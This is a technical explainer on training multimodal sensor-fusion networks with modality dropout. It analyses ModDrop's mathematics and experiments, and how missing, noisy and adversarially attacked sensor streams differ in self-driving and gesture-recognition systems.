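# Training sensor-fusion networks with missing input streams, and whether it protects them from attack

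## Absent, noisy and attacked input streams

A fusion network is a neural network that combines two or more input streams into one prediction. A stream is one source of input, such as a camera, a radar, a microphone or a text, and research papers usually call it a modality. Engineers combine streams because every sensor works badly in some conditions, and they hope the others will then make up for it. Often the others don't, and a network trained only on complete, undamaged inputs can fail badly when one stream disappears.

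Modality dropout, a common remedy for missing input streams, removes whole streams at random during training so that the network has to work with the rest. It is much less obvious whether this also helps when an attacker alters a stream that is still present. People use the word "robust" for handling missing streams, attacked streams and bad weather, so these cases need to be separated to answer that question.

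### How a fusion network combines its streams

A car may use a camera and a lidar to find other vehicles and pedestrians. The camera produces a grid of colour values. The lidar sends out laser pulses, times their return and produces a point cloud, a list of the positions where the pulses hit something. The two sensors complement each other, though not perfectly. *Integrating Multi-Modal Sensors* (Wei, Qin and colleagues, 2025) rates cameras as poor in rain and fog and medium at night, and lidar as medium in rain, poor in fog and strong at night. It rates radar high in all three conditions, but radar has low resolution.

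Builders can join the streams at different depths of the network.

- **Early fusion** merges the raw data before the network extracts anything from it, for instance by giving each lidar point the colour of the matching camera pixel.
- **Middle fusion** gives each stream its own encoder, a set of layers that turns raw data into features, and merges the features. In driving the usual meeting place is a bird's-eye-view grid, a map of the ground around the car, which *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes as the workhorse of the field.
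- **Late fusion** lets each stream produce its own list of detected objects and merges the lists.

Late fusion handles a lost sensor most naturally, because the other sensor's detector keeps working. *DecoratingFusion* (2025) says that this kind of fusion is coarse and often performs poorly. However, some theoretical work uses "late fusion" for networks that merge features just before the final layers, which Wei and colleagues would class as middle fusion.

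### Three faults of one stream

**The stream is absent.** If a cable breaks and the lidar stops sending data, the network still needs input in its place, so the software supplies a fill value, often zeros. *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?* (2026) tests this case on a version of nuScenes, a large public set of driving recordings, with a complete lidar blackout in one condition and blacked-out camera views in another. A constant fill value carries no information about the road, but the network can easily learn to ignore it because it is the same every time.

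**The stream carries noise or damage.** The network receives partly accurate data. The same paper simulates fog by degrading the images, deleting lidar points at a rate that depends on their distance, and weakening the remaining returns. Its simulated rain deletes points at random and shifts the rest slightly, and its snow adds points where no object exists. The amount of damage can vary. *Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion on BEVFusion* (2025) blocks between 0 and 90% of one sensor's input while the other stays clean. At 90%, the damaged stream is nearly absent, but the network may still use the accurate data in the remaining tenth.

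**An attacker has altered the stream.** The network receives data that can look ordinary but that the attacker chose to cause a wrong answer. In lidar spoofing, for example, the attacker fires laser pulses at the sensor to make it register points that are not there. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey, describes a 2022 spoofing attack that defeated all eight perception algorithms it was tested on, including ones that fuse camera and lidar. The survey also covers an attack called DejaVu, which only delays the data. Delaying genuine lidar data by one frame cut a detector's score by 88.5%.

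Some distortions that are called attacks don't belong in this third group. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, altered one sensor at a time in five published camera-radar networks, using eight distortions of the image and three of the radar points. The strongest Gaussian blur lowered the detection score of one network, CRN, from 0.473 to 0.353. Deleting 70% of the radar points lowered it only from 0.575 to 0.559, in separate runs that started from a higher clean score. These distortions have a fixed form and aren't fitted to the network's weaknesses, so they count as damage even when a person causes them, for example by using sound waves to shake a camera's stabiliser and blur its picture. The results are therefore much more useful for judging how much CRN depends on its camera than for estimating the worst that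 a skilled attacker could do.

### The single-stream attack, formally

Write the network as $f$, its input as $k$ streams $x_1, \dots, x_k$, and the correct answer as $y$. The loss $L$ is a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. Let $x_{-i}$ stand for all the streams except stream $i$. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries*, define the attack on stream $i$ as

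$$\delta^{(i)} = \arg\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon} L\big(f(x_i + \delta,\; x_{-i}),\, y\big).$$

The attack adds to stream $i$ whichever change $\delta$ of size at most $\epsilon$ raises the loss most, and leaves the other streams as they are. The attack size $\epsilon$ is the limit on the change, and $p$ determines how to measure it. With $p = \infty$, the limit applies to each input value separately, and with $p = 2$ it applies to the total length of the change, which is the square root of the summed squares. Yang and colleagues used an attack size of 16/256 on driving images, so no pixel value could move by more than a sixteenth of its range.

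The best $\delta$ depends on the whole input, including the streams that the attacker does not change. An attacker who solves this problem exactly for the car's camera must therefore also know the lidar's input at that moment. This assumption is deliberately strong because the definition describes a worst case.

Nobody can find the exact maximum for a large network, so attackers approximate it. In a white-box attack, they know the network's structure and weights and can compute the gradient of the loss, which gives how fast the loss rises as each input value rises. A black-box attacker lacks this access and relies on the network's outputs, another network or general knowledge of the sensor.

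The fast gradient method, FGM, computes the gradient once and takes a single step of the full permitted size. Yu, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Vulnerability to Adversarial Examples on Multimodal Data Fusion in Deep Learning*, give the version for a per-value limit, known as FGSM:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L\big).$$

Every value moves up or down by exactly $\epsilon$, in whichever direction increases the loss. If the limit is on the total length of the change, the attacker steps along the gradient itself and scales the step to length $\epsilon$.

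Projected gradient descent, PGD, takes many smaller steps of size $\alpha$. It computes a fresh gradient after each one and pulls the result back whenever it strays beyond the budget:

$$x^{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\big(x^t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L)\big).$$

In a single-stream attack both methods update only the values of the chosen stream. Yang and colleagues ran PGD for ten steps.

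PGD is normally stronger than a single-step attack, which relies on a gradient that may change direction a short way off. But poorly chosen settings can weaken PGD, so a network that withstands it in one test may still be vulnerable to other attacks. Yu and colleagues attacked the colour images of a network that labels street scenes from colour and thermal cameras. At an attack size of 10 on the 0–255 pixel scale, the network kept 41.9% of its clean score under the single-step attack and 52.8% under PGD, probably because of the number or size of PGD's steps.

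### Why training on complete inputs leaves a network fragile

Part of the reason is that the network was not trained on missing inputs. If every training example had a working lidar, the layers that merge the features never received a row of zeros, so training did not shape how they respond to one.

Most of the problem comes from joint training, in which all the streams share one loss. If lidar features reduce the loss quickly, little error remains to train the camera encoder, and the network ends up deciding mostly from lidar. This is called over-reliance, and it also occurs in speech recognisers that use both sound and lip movements. Under the greedy learner hypothesis, proposed by Wu, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2022) in *Characterizing and Overcoming the Greedy Nature of Learning*, the network comes to depend on whichever stream it learns from fastest and stops learning to use the rest.

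They also measured how much each branch depends on the other stream. Their network has one branch per stream, with connections that pass information between the branches. To test the colour branch, they replace the depth signal on those connections with its average over the training data and record the fraction of its accuracy that the branch loses. In a hand-gesture network, that fraction was 0.63. When they cut the depth branch off from colour, it lost only 0.01 of its accuracy, so the network was relying almost entirely on the depth camera.

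A very small model shows how this can come about. Fernando, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Multi-modal Sensor Learning via Multi-objective Optimization*, study a two-layer linear network, whose prediction in its simplest form is

$$\hat{y} = a_1 b_1 x_1 + a_2 b_2 x_2,$$

where $b_i$ is the encoder weight of stream $i$ and $a_i$ its weight in the fusion layer. The gradient for $b_1$ contains $a_1$ as a factor, and the gradient for $a_1$ contains $b_1$. If all the weights start near zero, they barely move at first. Then one stream pulls ahead: its two weights enlarge each other's gradients, and it soon explains as much of $y$ as it can on its own. The other stream's weights are still close to zero at that point, and training sits on a plateau. In this model the second stream does get learned eventually. A builder who stops on the plateau, though, has a fusion network in name only.

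A network does not necessarily learn the more useful stream first. In an example from Fernando and colleagues, statistical properties of the data determined the order, and the loss fell less when the network learned its first stream than when it learned its second. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Modality Competition*, prove a related result for a simplified network that adds up the features of two streams and is trained by gradient descent. The only encoders that learn good features are those whose random starting weights happen to correlate better with their streams. In an experiment on classifying items from pictures and text, the jointly trained image encoder got nothing right in some categories, including "fabric", where an image-only network had scored above zero.

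These accounts differ on what determines which stream the network comes to rely on (learning speed, data statistics or chance at the start of training), and the proofs concern networks far simpler than a car's. They agree that one stream can keep the network from learning to use another. Builders therefore have to measure which stream a network depends on, because they can't infer it from the quality of the sensors.

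Some detectors depend on lidar by design. They use it to propose where objects might be and use the camera only afterwards, so without lidar they have few usable proposals. *Reliability-Driven LiDAR-Camera Fusion for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2025) reports large performance drops for such detectors when the lidar malfunctions.

Still, a drop after the loss of a stream does not prove over-reliance, because the lost stream may have carried information that no other stream has. The detector in *SB-BEVFusion* (2026) scores 0.6737 with both sensors and 0.6448 with lidar alone, while the best camera-only result in the same comparison, from a different network, is 0.35. Cameras do not measure distance directly, so a camera-only detector would trail in any case. A fair test compares the fusion network, after it loses a stream, with a network trained only on the surviving stream. If the fusion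 network scores lower, better training could recover the difference.

### Which fault does the network have to survive?

A builder should first decide which of these problems to protect against, because the answer determines both the training and the test. If the concern is loose connectors, the builder can delete streams and measure how the network performs. If it is weather, the test needs realistic corruptions at several strengths. If it is an attacker, the builder has to state which stream the attacker can reach, what they know about the network and how large a change they can make, and then run an attack designed for that network. Passing one of these tests does not show that a network will pass the others. Yang and colleagues found that standard fusion networks fail the attack test.

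Yang and colleagues assume that only one stream will fail at a time, arguing that sensors without a physical link rarely fail together. This seems right for a broken cable, but fog affects the camera and the lidar at the same time. Of the five weather conditions simulated in *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?*, only night leaves the lidar untouched. Attackers can also target more than one sensor. *Safety in Embodied AI* describes 3D-printed objects that fooled camera and lidar together. Single-stream results therefore cover only the easier part of the problem, where at least one source is still accurate.

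### How researchers score the results

The experiments on gestures, driving and speech use different measures. Authors report most of these as either fractions or percentages, so 0.67 and 67 can be the same score.

| Measure | What it means | Better |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of inputs that the network classifies correctly | Higher |
| Jaccard index, or intersection over union (IoU) | Overlap between the predicted and the true region, divided by the area the two cover together; for gestures, the regions are stretches of video frames | Higher |
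| Mean average precision (mAP) | Average precision combines how many detections are right with how many objects the detector finds, over all confidence thresholds; mAP is its mean over object classes | Higher |
| nuScenes detection score (NDS) | Half mAP, half a score for errors in position, size, orientation, speed and attributes such as "parked" | Higher |
| Word error rate (WER) | Wrong, missing and extra words, divided by the number of words in the correct transcript | Lower |
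| Character error rate (CER) | The same count, made on characters | Lower |

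## The basic procedure: ModDrop and how random dropping works

Modality dropout extends ordinary dropout, which switches off individual units of a network at random during training. According to *Dropout* (2014), this stops units from adapting too closely to one another, because every training step uses a different thinned version of the network. In *ModDrop*, Neverova, Wolf and colleagues (2015) applied the same idea to whole input streams. They wanted a gesture recogniser that would still work with an input missing and would not learn accidental links between its inputs.

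Neverova and colleagues mainly used data from ChaLearn 2014, a competition set of 13,858 Italian conversational gestures recorded with a depth camera. The recogniser has to find and name 20 kinds of gesture and ignore all other movement. They added sound from the previous year's competition, in which the performers spoke a word or short phrase with the same meaning as the gesture.

The network reads blocks of five video frames through four paths. Two paths each receive a grey-scale and a depth picture of one hand. The third receives the body pose, a list of joint positions, speeds and angles that software computes from the depth camera. The fourth receives the sound as a spectrogram, a picture of how much energy each frequency has over time. Each path counts as one stream below, although three of them start from the same camera.

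### Preparing the network before dropping anything

Neverova and colleagues first train each path alone to recognise gestures. They argue that a single network fed all the inputs at once would overfit some and underfit others. This pretraining also partly addresses the over-reliance problem, since every encoder learns useful features before a faster-learning stream can dominate the shared loss.

Training a path alone requires labels that match its input. In a one-handed gesture the idle hand shows nothing useful, so the researchers measure how far each hand travels, give the gesture's label to the hand that moved further, and label the other "no action". They also mirror the left-hand videos so that both hand paths can share weights.

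The next step is to join the paths. Connecting them with random weights would quickly spoil what they have learned, so the researchers choose starting weights that make the joined network average the four paths. The shared layer has 84 units: 21 for each path, one per gesture plus one for "no action". Write $z^{(k)}$ for the features that path $k$ delivers and $h^{(k)}$ for its 21 units in the shared layer. Then

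$$h^{(k)} = \sigma\Big(W^{(k,k)}z^{(k)} + \gamma\sum_{m\neq k}W^{(m,k)}z^{(m)} + b^{(k)}\Big).$$

Here $\sigma$ is the activation function, $b^{(k)}$ is a constant offset, and $W^{(m,k)}$ holds the weights from path $m$ to the units of path $k$. At first $\gamma$ is 0, so each group of units receives only its own path's features. The output layer adds up the groups with equal weight $1/K$, where $K$ is the number of paths, and turns the result into probabilities:

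$$o = \mathrm{softmax}\Big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} h^{(k)}\Big).$$

This gives the normalised geometric mean of the paths' separate predictions. The last step of the paper's formula omits $1/K$, which would turn the mean into a plain product. A path that gives a class a probability near zero can greatly lower the geometric mean for that class. Suppose there are two classes, and one path gives the first a probability of 0.9 while the other path gives it 0.01. The ordinary average is 0.455, but the normalised geometric mean is 0.23. Neverova and colleagues found that one weak path could badly damage the whole network, and they blamed the multiplicative fusion.

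Then they set $\gamma$ to 1. The weights between different paths, which start at zero, can now grow, so training can move away from the plain average wherever a combination of streams predicts better. Random dropping begins in this phase.

### What random dropping trains the network to do

For each training example, the procedure randomly keeps or drops each stream, independently of the others. It keeps stream $k$ with probability $p^{(k)}$ and otherwise replaces it with zeros. The network then predicts the gesture from the remaining streams, and training updates the weights as usual. *Do More Modalities Always Help?* (2026) also lists a mask token and a learned vector as possible replacements for a dropped stream.

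The ideal would be a network that does well with any set of streams. Neverova and colleagues write this as a sum over all subsets $S$ of the streams:

$$\mathcal{L}_\Sigma = \sum_{S} \mathcal{L}[S] + \alpha \sum_{h} \|W_h\|^2.$$

$\mathcal{L}[S]$ is the loss when only the streams in $S$ are present, and the second sum is a standard penalty on large weights. Four streams have 16 subsets, including the empty one. Computing all of these losses for every example would take about 16 times the work, and the number doubles with each further stream. Random dropping computes one of them per example. If every stream has the same keep probability $p$, the average loss over many draws is

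$$\sum_{S} p^{|S|}(1-p)^{K-|S|}\,\mathcal{L}[S],$$

where $|S|$ is the number of streams present.

Neverova and colleagues used a drop probability of 10%. With four streams, all of them are kept in $0.9^4$, or 65.6%, of examples. Exactly one is missing in $4 \times 0.9^3 \times 0.1$, or 29.2%, two in 4.9%, and three in 0.36%. All four are missing in one example in ten thousand, and the network can learn nothing from such an example except how common each answer is. Some later schemes never drop every stream. For instance, *Training Strategies for Modality Dropout Resilient Multi-Modal Target Speaker Extraction* (2025) uses both streams, only the first, or only the second, with equal probability.

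Random dropping therefore only loosely approximates the ideal objective, which gives all subsets the same weight. At a 10% drop probability, the complete set gets 729 times the weight of any single stream (0.6561 against 0.0009). The weights would be equal at a drop probability of 50%, but then only one training example in 16 would be complete. Pretraining makes up for some of the imbalance, because each path learns to recognise gestures alone before dropping starts.

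### Why dropping spreads the decision over the streams

A linear model with squared loss shows the effect exactly. For a training example with correct answer $y$, stream $m$ contributes $s_m$ to the prediction. When every stream is present, the prediction is $\sum_m s_m$. During training it is $\sum_m \delta_m s_m$, where $\delta_m$ is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise.

For any random quantity $Z$, the expected value of $(y-Z)^2$ equals $(y-\mathbb{E}[Z])^2$ plus the variance of $Z$. Here $Z$ is the sum of the surviving contributions, and its mean is $p\sum_m s_m$. Each $\delta_m$ has variance $p(1-p)$, and the variances add up because the draws are independent. So the expected loss is

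$$\Big(y - p\sum_m s_m\Big)^2 + p(1-p)\sum_m s_m^2.$$

The second term penalizes relying heavily on one stream. For a given total contribution, the sum of squares is largest when a single stream supplies all of it and smallest when every stream supplies the same share.

Suppose that $y = 1$, $p = 0.9$, and either of two streams could supply the answer alone. If the first contributes 1 and the second 0, the expected loss is $0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10$. If each contributes 0.5, it is $0.01 + 0.045 = 0.055$. On complete inputs, both solutions have zero loss, so training on them does not favor the even split, and the network can keep relying on whichever stream it learned first.

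In this model, the protection slightly reduces accuracy on complete inputs. The best equal contributions are about 0.526 each, so they add up to 1.053 when both streams are present, and the prediction overshoots slightly. Each contribution is a little more than half because it must partly compensate when the other stream is missing.

Ordinary dropout also spreads a decision, but across single input values. In the linear model with squared loss, it acts as a penalty of $p(1-p)\sum_i (w_i x_i)^2$, where $x_i$ is one input value and $w_i$ its weight. *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization* (2013) shows more generally that this kind of noise acts as a penalty in generalised linear models, a family that includes logistic regression.

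A network can make the ordinary dropout penalty very small without using a second stream. Suppose a stream has 196 input values that contribute a total of 1 to the prediction. Ordinary dropout removes values independently, so its penalty depends on the sum of their squared contributions, which is only 1/196 if they contribute equally. Modality dropout removes all 196 values together, so its penalty depends on the square of their total contribution, which is still 1. A network that tolerates scattered missing pixels can therefore still fail when it loses a whole camera.

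These formulas describe the average over all random draws, but real training uses one draw at a time. *Asymptotics of Stochastic Gradient Descent with Dropout Regularization in Linear Models* (2024) notes that there is still little theory for that process, even for ordinary dropout.

### Correlated and uncorrelated streams

The exact loss has a second form that shows when dropping makes a difference:

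$$p\Big(y-\sum_m s_m\Big)^2 + (1-p)\,y^2 - 2p(1-p)\sum_{k<m}s_k s_m.$$

The first term is the loss on the complete input, scaled by $p$. The second does not depend on the weights. The third lowers the loss whenever two streams push the prediction in the same direction.

If all inputs have zero mean and the streams are uncorrelated, the products $s_k s_m$ average to zero over the data. The best linear weights are then the same with and without dropping. This makes sense, because a stream cannot replace another if the two are uncorrelated. If the streams are correlated, the third term matters, and training favours weights that make their contributions agree.

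Neverova and colleagues reach a similar result for a one-layer network with sigmoid output units, which squash a sum $s$ into a value between 0 and 1. Their loss is cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. An exact answer is not available here, so they replace the average of the sigmoid with the sigmoid of the average and then approximate the curve by a straight line. In the notation used above, they obtain

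$$\tilde{E} \approx pE_\Sigma - \lambda\,\sigma'(s)\,p(1-p)\sum_{k}\sum_{m\neq k}s_k s_m.$$

$\tilde{E}$ is the expected error with dropping, $E_\Sigma$ is the error of the complete network, and $\lambda$ sets the steepness of the sigmoid.

They give the derivative of the sigmoid as $\sigma(s)/(1-\sigma(s))$, but it should be $\lambda\sigma(s)(1-\sigma(s))$. For confident predictions, where $\sigma(s)$ approaches 1, their expression grows without limit, while the correct one shrinks to zero. They also write that the effect weakens as a unit saturates, which is true of the correct derivative but not of theirs.

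The other problem is the double sum, which counts every pair of streams twice, once as $s_k s_m$ and once as $s_m s_k$. Differentiating it therefore gives twice the gradient the derivation started from. The sum should run over each pair once, as it does in the exact result. Neither correction changes the sign of the term, so the qualitative conclusion still holds.

They conclude, much as the linear model suggests, that the extra term tends to vanish for independent streams and ties the corresponding weights together for correlated ones. They add that the weights need a separate penalty to stop them from growing too large. Taken literally, their formula would let the error fall without limit as the weights of two agreeing streams grow, but the true expected cross-entropy can never be negative. The approximation is therefore useful only while the weights and contributions are moderate.

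The mathematics also omits most of what makes a deep network hard to train. It treats the inputs to the last layer as fixed, but dropping input streams during training also changes the encoders that produce them. It explains why the method should encourage a network to use overlapping information, but the size of the benefit has to be measured in experiments.

### Handwritten digits cut into quarters

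Neverova and colleagues first tried the method on MNIST, a standard set of small pictures of handwritten digits with 60,000 training and 10,000 test examples. They cut each picture into quarters and treated each quarter as a stream. Each quarter had its own path of 125 units, and the paths joined in a shared layer of 40 units.

Both versions in the comparison had pretrained paths and 20% ordinary dropout on the input pixels. The ModDrop version also dropped each quarter of the picture with a probability of 10% during training. The researchers then covered quarters of the test pictures. The second column below shows the calculated share of ModDrop's training examples with the same number of quarters missing.

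| Quarters covered in the test | Share of ModDrop training examples | Error, ordinary dropout only | Error, with ModDrop added |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.6% | 1.02% | 1.02% |
| One | 29.2% | 10.74% | 2.30% |
| Two | 4.9% | 35.91% | 7.19% |
| Three | 0.36% | 68.03% | 24.88% |

On complete pictures, the two networks each made 102 errors. With one quarter covered, the network trained with ModDrop made 79% fewer errors than the one trained without it. With three quarters covered, it made 63% fewer, although this was 81 times rarer in training than having one quarter covered. In one pass through the data, the network would see each particular quarter on its own only about 54 times.

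So the network can get better at handling a pattern of missing streams without training on it often. Examples with one quarter missing probably help with the rarer cases too, because they force the network to rely less on any single quarter. Pretraining alone clearly wasn't enough, since the network without ModDrop was also pretrained.

Ordinary dropout wasn't enough either. It removed a fifth of the pixels from each training picture, but the chance of removing all 196 pixels of a quarter at once is about 1 in $10^{137}$. The network was therefore trained on many pictures with scattered missing pixels, but essentially none with a whole quarter missing.

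These results do not show how close 24.88% is to the best possible error. A quarter of a digit is often ambiguous, and a fair comparison would need a network trained on single quarters. The test is also easy in some respects, because the quarters of a picture have the same size and format, and strokes continue from one to the next. This makes them far more alike than sound and body pose.

### Gestures with sound

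The gesture experiment is closer to a real fusion problem. Neverova and colleagues again used 20% ordinary dropout on the input and a 10% drop probability for whole streams, which they chose on the validation data. They added the parts of the method one at a time and measured the accuracy for individual blocks of frames, with all streams present:

| Training method | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|
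| None of the additions | 91.94% |
| Ordinary dropout | 93.33% |
| Pretrained paths | 94.96% |
| Pretrained paths and ordinary dropout | 96.31% |
| The same, with the shared layers starting as an average | 96.77% |
| The same, with ModDrop | 96.81% |

Pretraining accounts for much of the improvement on complete inputs, and ModDrop for almost none. Neverova and colleagues count ModDrop's 0.04 percentage points as a further gain, but a difference that small means little without repeated training runs. It is safer to conclude that ModDrop did no harm here. Random dropping has hurt performance in other systems, such as *AffectVerse* (2026), an emotion-recognition system in which a 15% drop probability lowered the score on complete inputs by 0.57 points.

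The team's winning competition entry did not use ModDrop and scored 0.850 on the Jaccard index. A later version with ModDrop reached 0.870, but the researchers had also enlarged the network and reworked several of its paths, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain, if any, came from ModDrop.

The benefit appears when a stream goes missing. The table shows percentage accuracy when a stream is absent and when it has 50% pepper noise, which normally means turning random pixels black.

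| Affected stream | Absent, ordinary dropout only | Absent, with ModDrop | Noisy, ordinary dropout only | Noisy, with ModDrop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left hand | 89.09 | 91.87 | 95.36 | 95.75 |
| Right hand | 81.25 | 85.36 | 95.48 | 95.92 |
| Both hands | 53.13 | 73.28 | 94.55 | 95.06 |
| Body pose | 38.41 | 92.82 | 93.31 | 94.28 |
| Sound | 84.10 | 92.59 | 94.76 | 94.96 |

When body pose is missing, training with dropped streams raises accuracy from 38.41% to 92.82%, so the other streams contained nearly all the information needed for the task. The network trained without dropping hadn't learned to work without the pose. The fill value may have made things worse. The pose data has an average of zero after scaling, so a path trained only on complete inputs treats a row of zeros as an average posture. That path can then make a confident wrong prediction, and the multiplicative fusion gives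 that prediction a lot of influence. Training with dropped streams lets the network learn that exact zeros carry no information.

The 92.82% overstates how well the system would survive a real failure of the pose tracker, because the system also uses the tracker's hand positions to crop the hand images from the video. If the tracker failed, the two hand streams would lose their input or show the wrong part of the scene. The test removes the pose from the network but must leave those positions in place. Builders should check for such shared dependencies before treating two streams as independent backups.

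ModDrop only partly solves the harder case of losing both hand streams. With only body pose and sound left, accuracy is 73.28% and the Jaccard index is 0.680. A network that Neverova and colleagues trained on body pose alone scored between 0.823 and 0.831, depending on how far apart its frames were in time. The fusion network did clearly worse with two streams than the specialised network did with one of them. By the fair test described in the previous section, better training could recover much of that loss.

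At a 10% drop probability, only 0.81% of examples lose both hand streams and keep the other two. This rarity may be part of the reason, although the MNIST network performed quite well with rare combinations. The result for missing sound is more encouraging. The network scored 0.854 without sound, close to the 0.859 to 0.868 scored by networks that had no sound path and included the longest frame spacing.

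More recent work suggests that the basic method is a solid baseline but not the best available. *No Modality Left Behind* (2025) tests it on medical data using balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each class. The basic method scored 0.45 when every training case was complete and 0.44 when only a quarter were. A newer method that generates a model to suit the available data scored 0.49 and 0.46 in the same two conditions.

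### Small gains under noise

ModDrop helped much less with pepper noise than with missing inputs. In the gesture experiment, it improved accuracy on noisy inputs by 0.20 to 0.97 percentage points. On MNIST, it reduced error from 1.74% to 1.56% when one quarter of the image was noisy, and from 7.27% to 6.42% when all four quarters were.

The gains against noise could hardly have been large, because the noise did little harm, so a fairer measure is the share of the harm that ModDrop removed. Without ModDrop, a missing sound stream lowered the gesture network's accuracy by 12.7 points; with it, the loss was 4.2. Noise in the sound lowered accuracy by 2.0 points without ModDrop and 1.9 with it. For body pose, ModDrop removed 93% of the loss from absence but 27% of the loss from noise. The hands fit this pattern less well. For the right hand alone, the reductions were 26% for absence and 31% for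 noise.

Ordinary dropout probably explains why both networks handled the noise well. It deletes scattered input values during training, which is nearly what pepper noise does in the test. ModDrop also trains the network with entire streams missing, which is a different problem. Neverova and colleagues conclude that their method makes the network much more stable against both corruption and loss, but their results support the claim about loss far better than the claim about corruption.

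The contrast suggests that a network mostly learns to handle the faults it was trained on. Neither kind of dropout trains it on a stream that is present and plausible but wrong. Neverova and colleagues did not test an attack, and their noise results don't show how the network would respond to one, because pepper noise is random.

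## Choosing what to drop, how often, and what to put in its place

Neverova and colleagues dropped each stream independently in each training example, using the same 10% probability for every stream, and filled the dropped streams with zeros. Later studies have changed all of these settings, but rarely one at a time, and many of the reported gains are small. The results therefore give builders sensible starting values but few firm rules.

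### What replaces the stream

Most systems replace a missing stream with zeros, and whether that works depends on what a zero normally means in that stream. *MSNN-LINet* (Clinger, 2026) classified indoor scenes from colour and depth pictures. In the depth pictures, a zero already marked a pixel without a reading, but in a colour picture a zero is black, which a working camera also produces in the dark. In the gesture recogniser, zero was the average body posture, so the network could easily treat a missing pose as a real one.

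An average over the dataset has the same problem if real readings often come close to it, but it keeps the values that later layers receive in their usual range. It can also show that a stream is missing when no real reading would match it. For instance, the average of thousands of photographs is a grey blur that no working camera produces.

A more direct solution is to flag missing values. In *When More Modalities Hurt*, Zafar, Nowaczyk and colleagues (2026) diagnosed truck engines from technicians' written complaints, fault codes and sensor readings. Over 80% of the sensor values were missing. For each of 525 groups of readings, their network receives six numbers and six yes-or-no flags that show whether the truck had updated each number.

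Chumachenko, Iosifidis and Gabbouj (2022), in *Self-attention fusion for audiovisual emotion recognition with incomplete data*, tried three ways of removing or weakening a stream in a network that recognises seven emotions from the faces and voices of 24 speakers. The first replaces the sound or the video with zeros. The second, soft dropping, multiplies one stream by a random number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 and the other by $1-\alpha$. The third replaces a stream with random numbers of mean zero and variance one.

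This was not a clean three-way comparison. The researchers trained one set of networks on a mixture of complete, zeroed and softly scaled examples, so the results don't show what soft dropping contributed. They trained and tested another set with noise in place of the missing stream. The table gives percentage accuracy for the best-performing fusion design.

| Training | Both streams | Sound only | Video only |
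|---|---|---|---|
| No dropping | 76.00 | 18.58 | 22.83 |
| Zeros and soft dropping | 81.58 | 58.08 | 72.83 |
| Noise, tested with noise | 78.25 | 58.25 | 71.66 |

In eight of the study's nine fusion designs, training with noise gave lower accuracy on complete inputs than training with zeros. The average difference across all nine was 1.3 points. This slightly favours zeros for a sensor that stops sending data. Noise is the more natural choice for a sensor that fails by sending static, and the experiment doesn't show how well a network trained with zeros would handle static.

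Soft dropping is probably a poor substitute for either. Multiplying a stream by 0.3 makes it weaker but removes no information, because later layers can amplify it. The factor falls below 0.1 in only one draw in ten, so the network gets little training with a stream that is effectively missing.

No fill value helps if the network's structure requires the missing stream. Two of the nine designs merged sound and video in one direction only. With the sound missing, one of them scored 13.33% whether or not it was trained with zero dropping, which is about what guessing among seven emotions would give.

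A learned vector is a fill value that training adjusts along with the network's weights. Clinger decided against using one in his network, LINet, which adds colour and depth features together at every layer. LINet's convolutions have no constant offsets, so a stream of zeros adds nothing to the sums. He wanted the network to learn from whatever was present, and he argued that a learned vector would teach it a special response to absence. That argument is reasonable for LINet, but he did not test a learned vector. The builder may want that special response in a stream where zero is an ordinary reading.

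Attention-based networks don't need a fill value, because they accept inputs of varying length. *AffectVerse* has a module that predicts how the emotion in a video will develop. When training drops the sound or the video, this module leaves that stream out and uses a separate set of weights to combine predictions from a single stream.

### Where to remove it

A builder can blank the raw input or the features that the encoder produces from it. These are different in most networks because constant offsets turn a blank picture into nonzero features, though LINet is designed to avoid this.

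A stream can be dropped by blanking either its raw input or the features its encoder produces. Blanking the raw input trains the encoder on blank data. If the features are blanked instead, the merging layers receive exact zeros, but the encoder never trains on blank input. Zafar and colleagues blank the features, setting all 64 numbers from a dropped stream's encoder to zero. The deployed software then has to zero the features too when a sensor fails. If it passes a black frame from a failed camera through the encoder, the merging layers receive features they never received in training.

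The builder should remove a stream before it mixes with the others. *AffectVerse* drops streams only after a language model has processed video, sound and text together, so the sound features may still carry information from the video that training was meant to remove. That would make the task easier than coping with a real camera failure.

### Which data lose a stream together

When the streams to drop are drawn separately for each example, every batch mixes complete and incomplete inputs, and each weight update balances them. Zafar and colleagues instead made one draw per batch, so each update was based on a single combination of streams. Each training run used about 708 of their 885 examples in batches of 32, which gives 23 batches per pass through the data. At their drop probability of 20%, a batch with sensor readings alone came up less than once per pass. If they had drawn per example,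 about two in three batches would have included at least one example with sensor readings alone.

Batch normalisation layers rescale features by their mean and spread over the batch. When streams are dropped per example, the zeros that replace them distort both statistics, as well as the running averages that the network uses after training. LINet avoids this by computing these statistics only from examples in which the stream is present.

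For data collected over time, the builder also has to decide how long a dropped stream stays missing. Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Sequential Modality Dropout for Robust Multi-Modal Sequential Recommendation*, trained networks to predict a shopper's next purchase from the pictures and descriptions of earlier ones. Each time they dropped a stream, they removed all the pictures or all the descriptions from a shopper's history. They argued that real catalogues tend to lose data in blocks, for instance when an image server fails.

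This training also helped with scattered gaps. Yang and Zhang tested one network on histories where each item independently had a 95% chance of losing its picture and description. Trained with dropping, the network kept 61% of its score on complete data, compared with 22% without dropping. They didn't train a version by dropping data item by item, which might have done better still on this test.

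Random channel ablation, which is easily confused with dropping streams, removes channels individually. Suppose an early-fusion network receives red, green, blue and depth as four channels, and training removes each independently with a probability of 20%. Depth then disappears in 20% of examples, but all three colour channels disappear together in only 0.8%, so the network rarely trains without the camera. To train it for a missing camera, the builder has to remove the three colour channels as a group.

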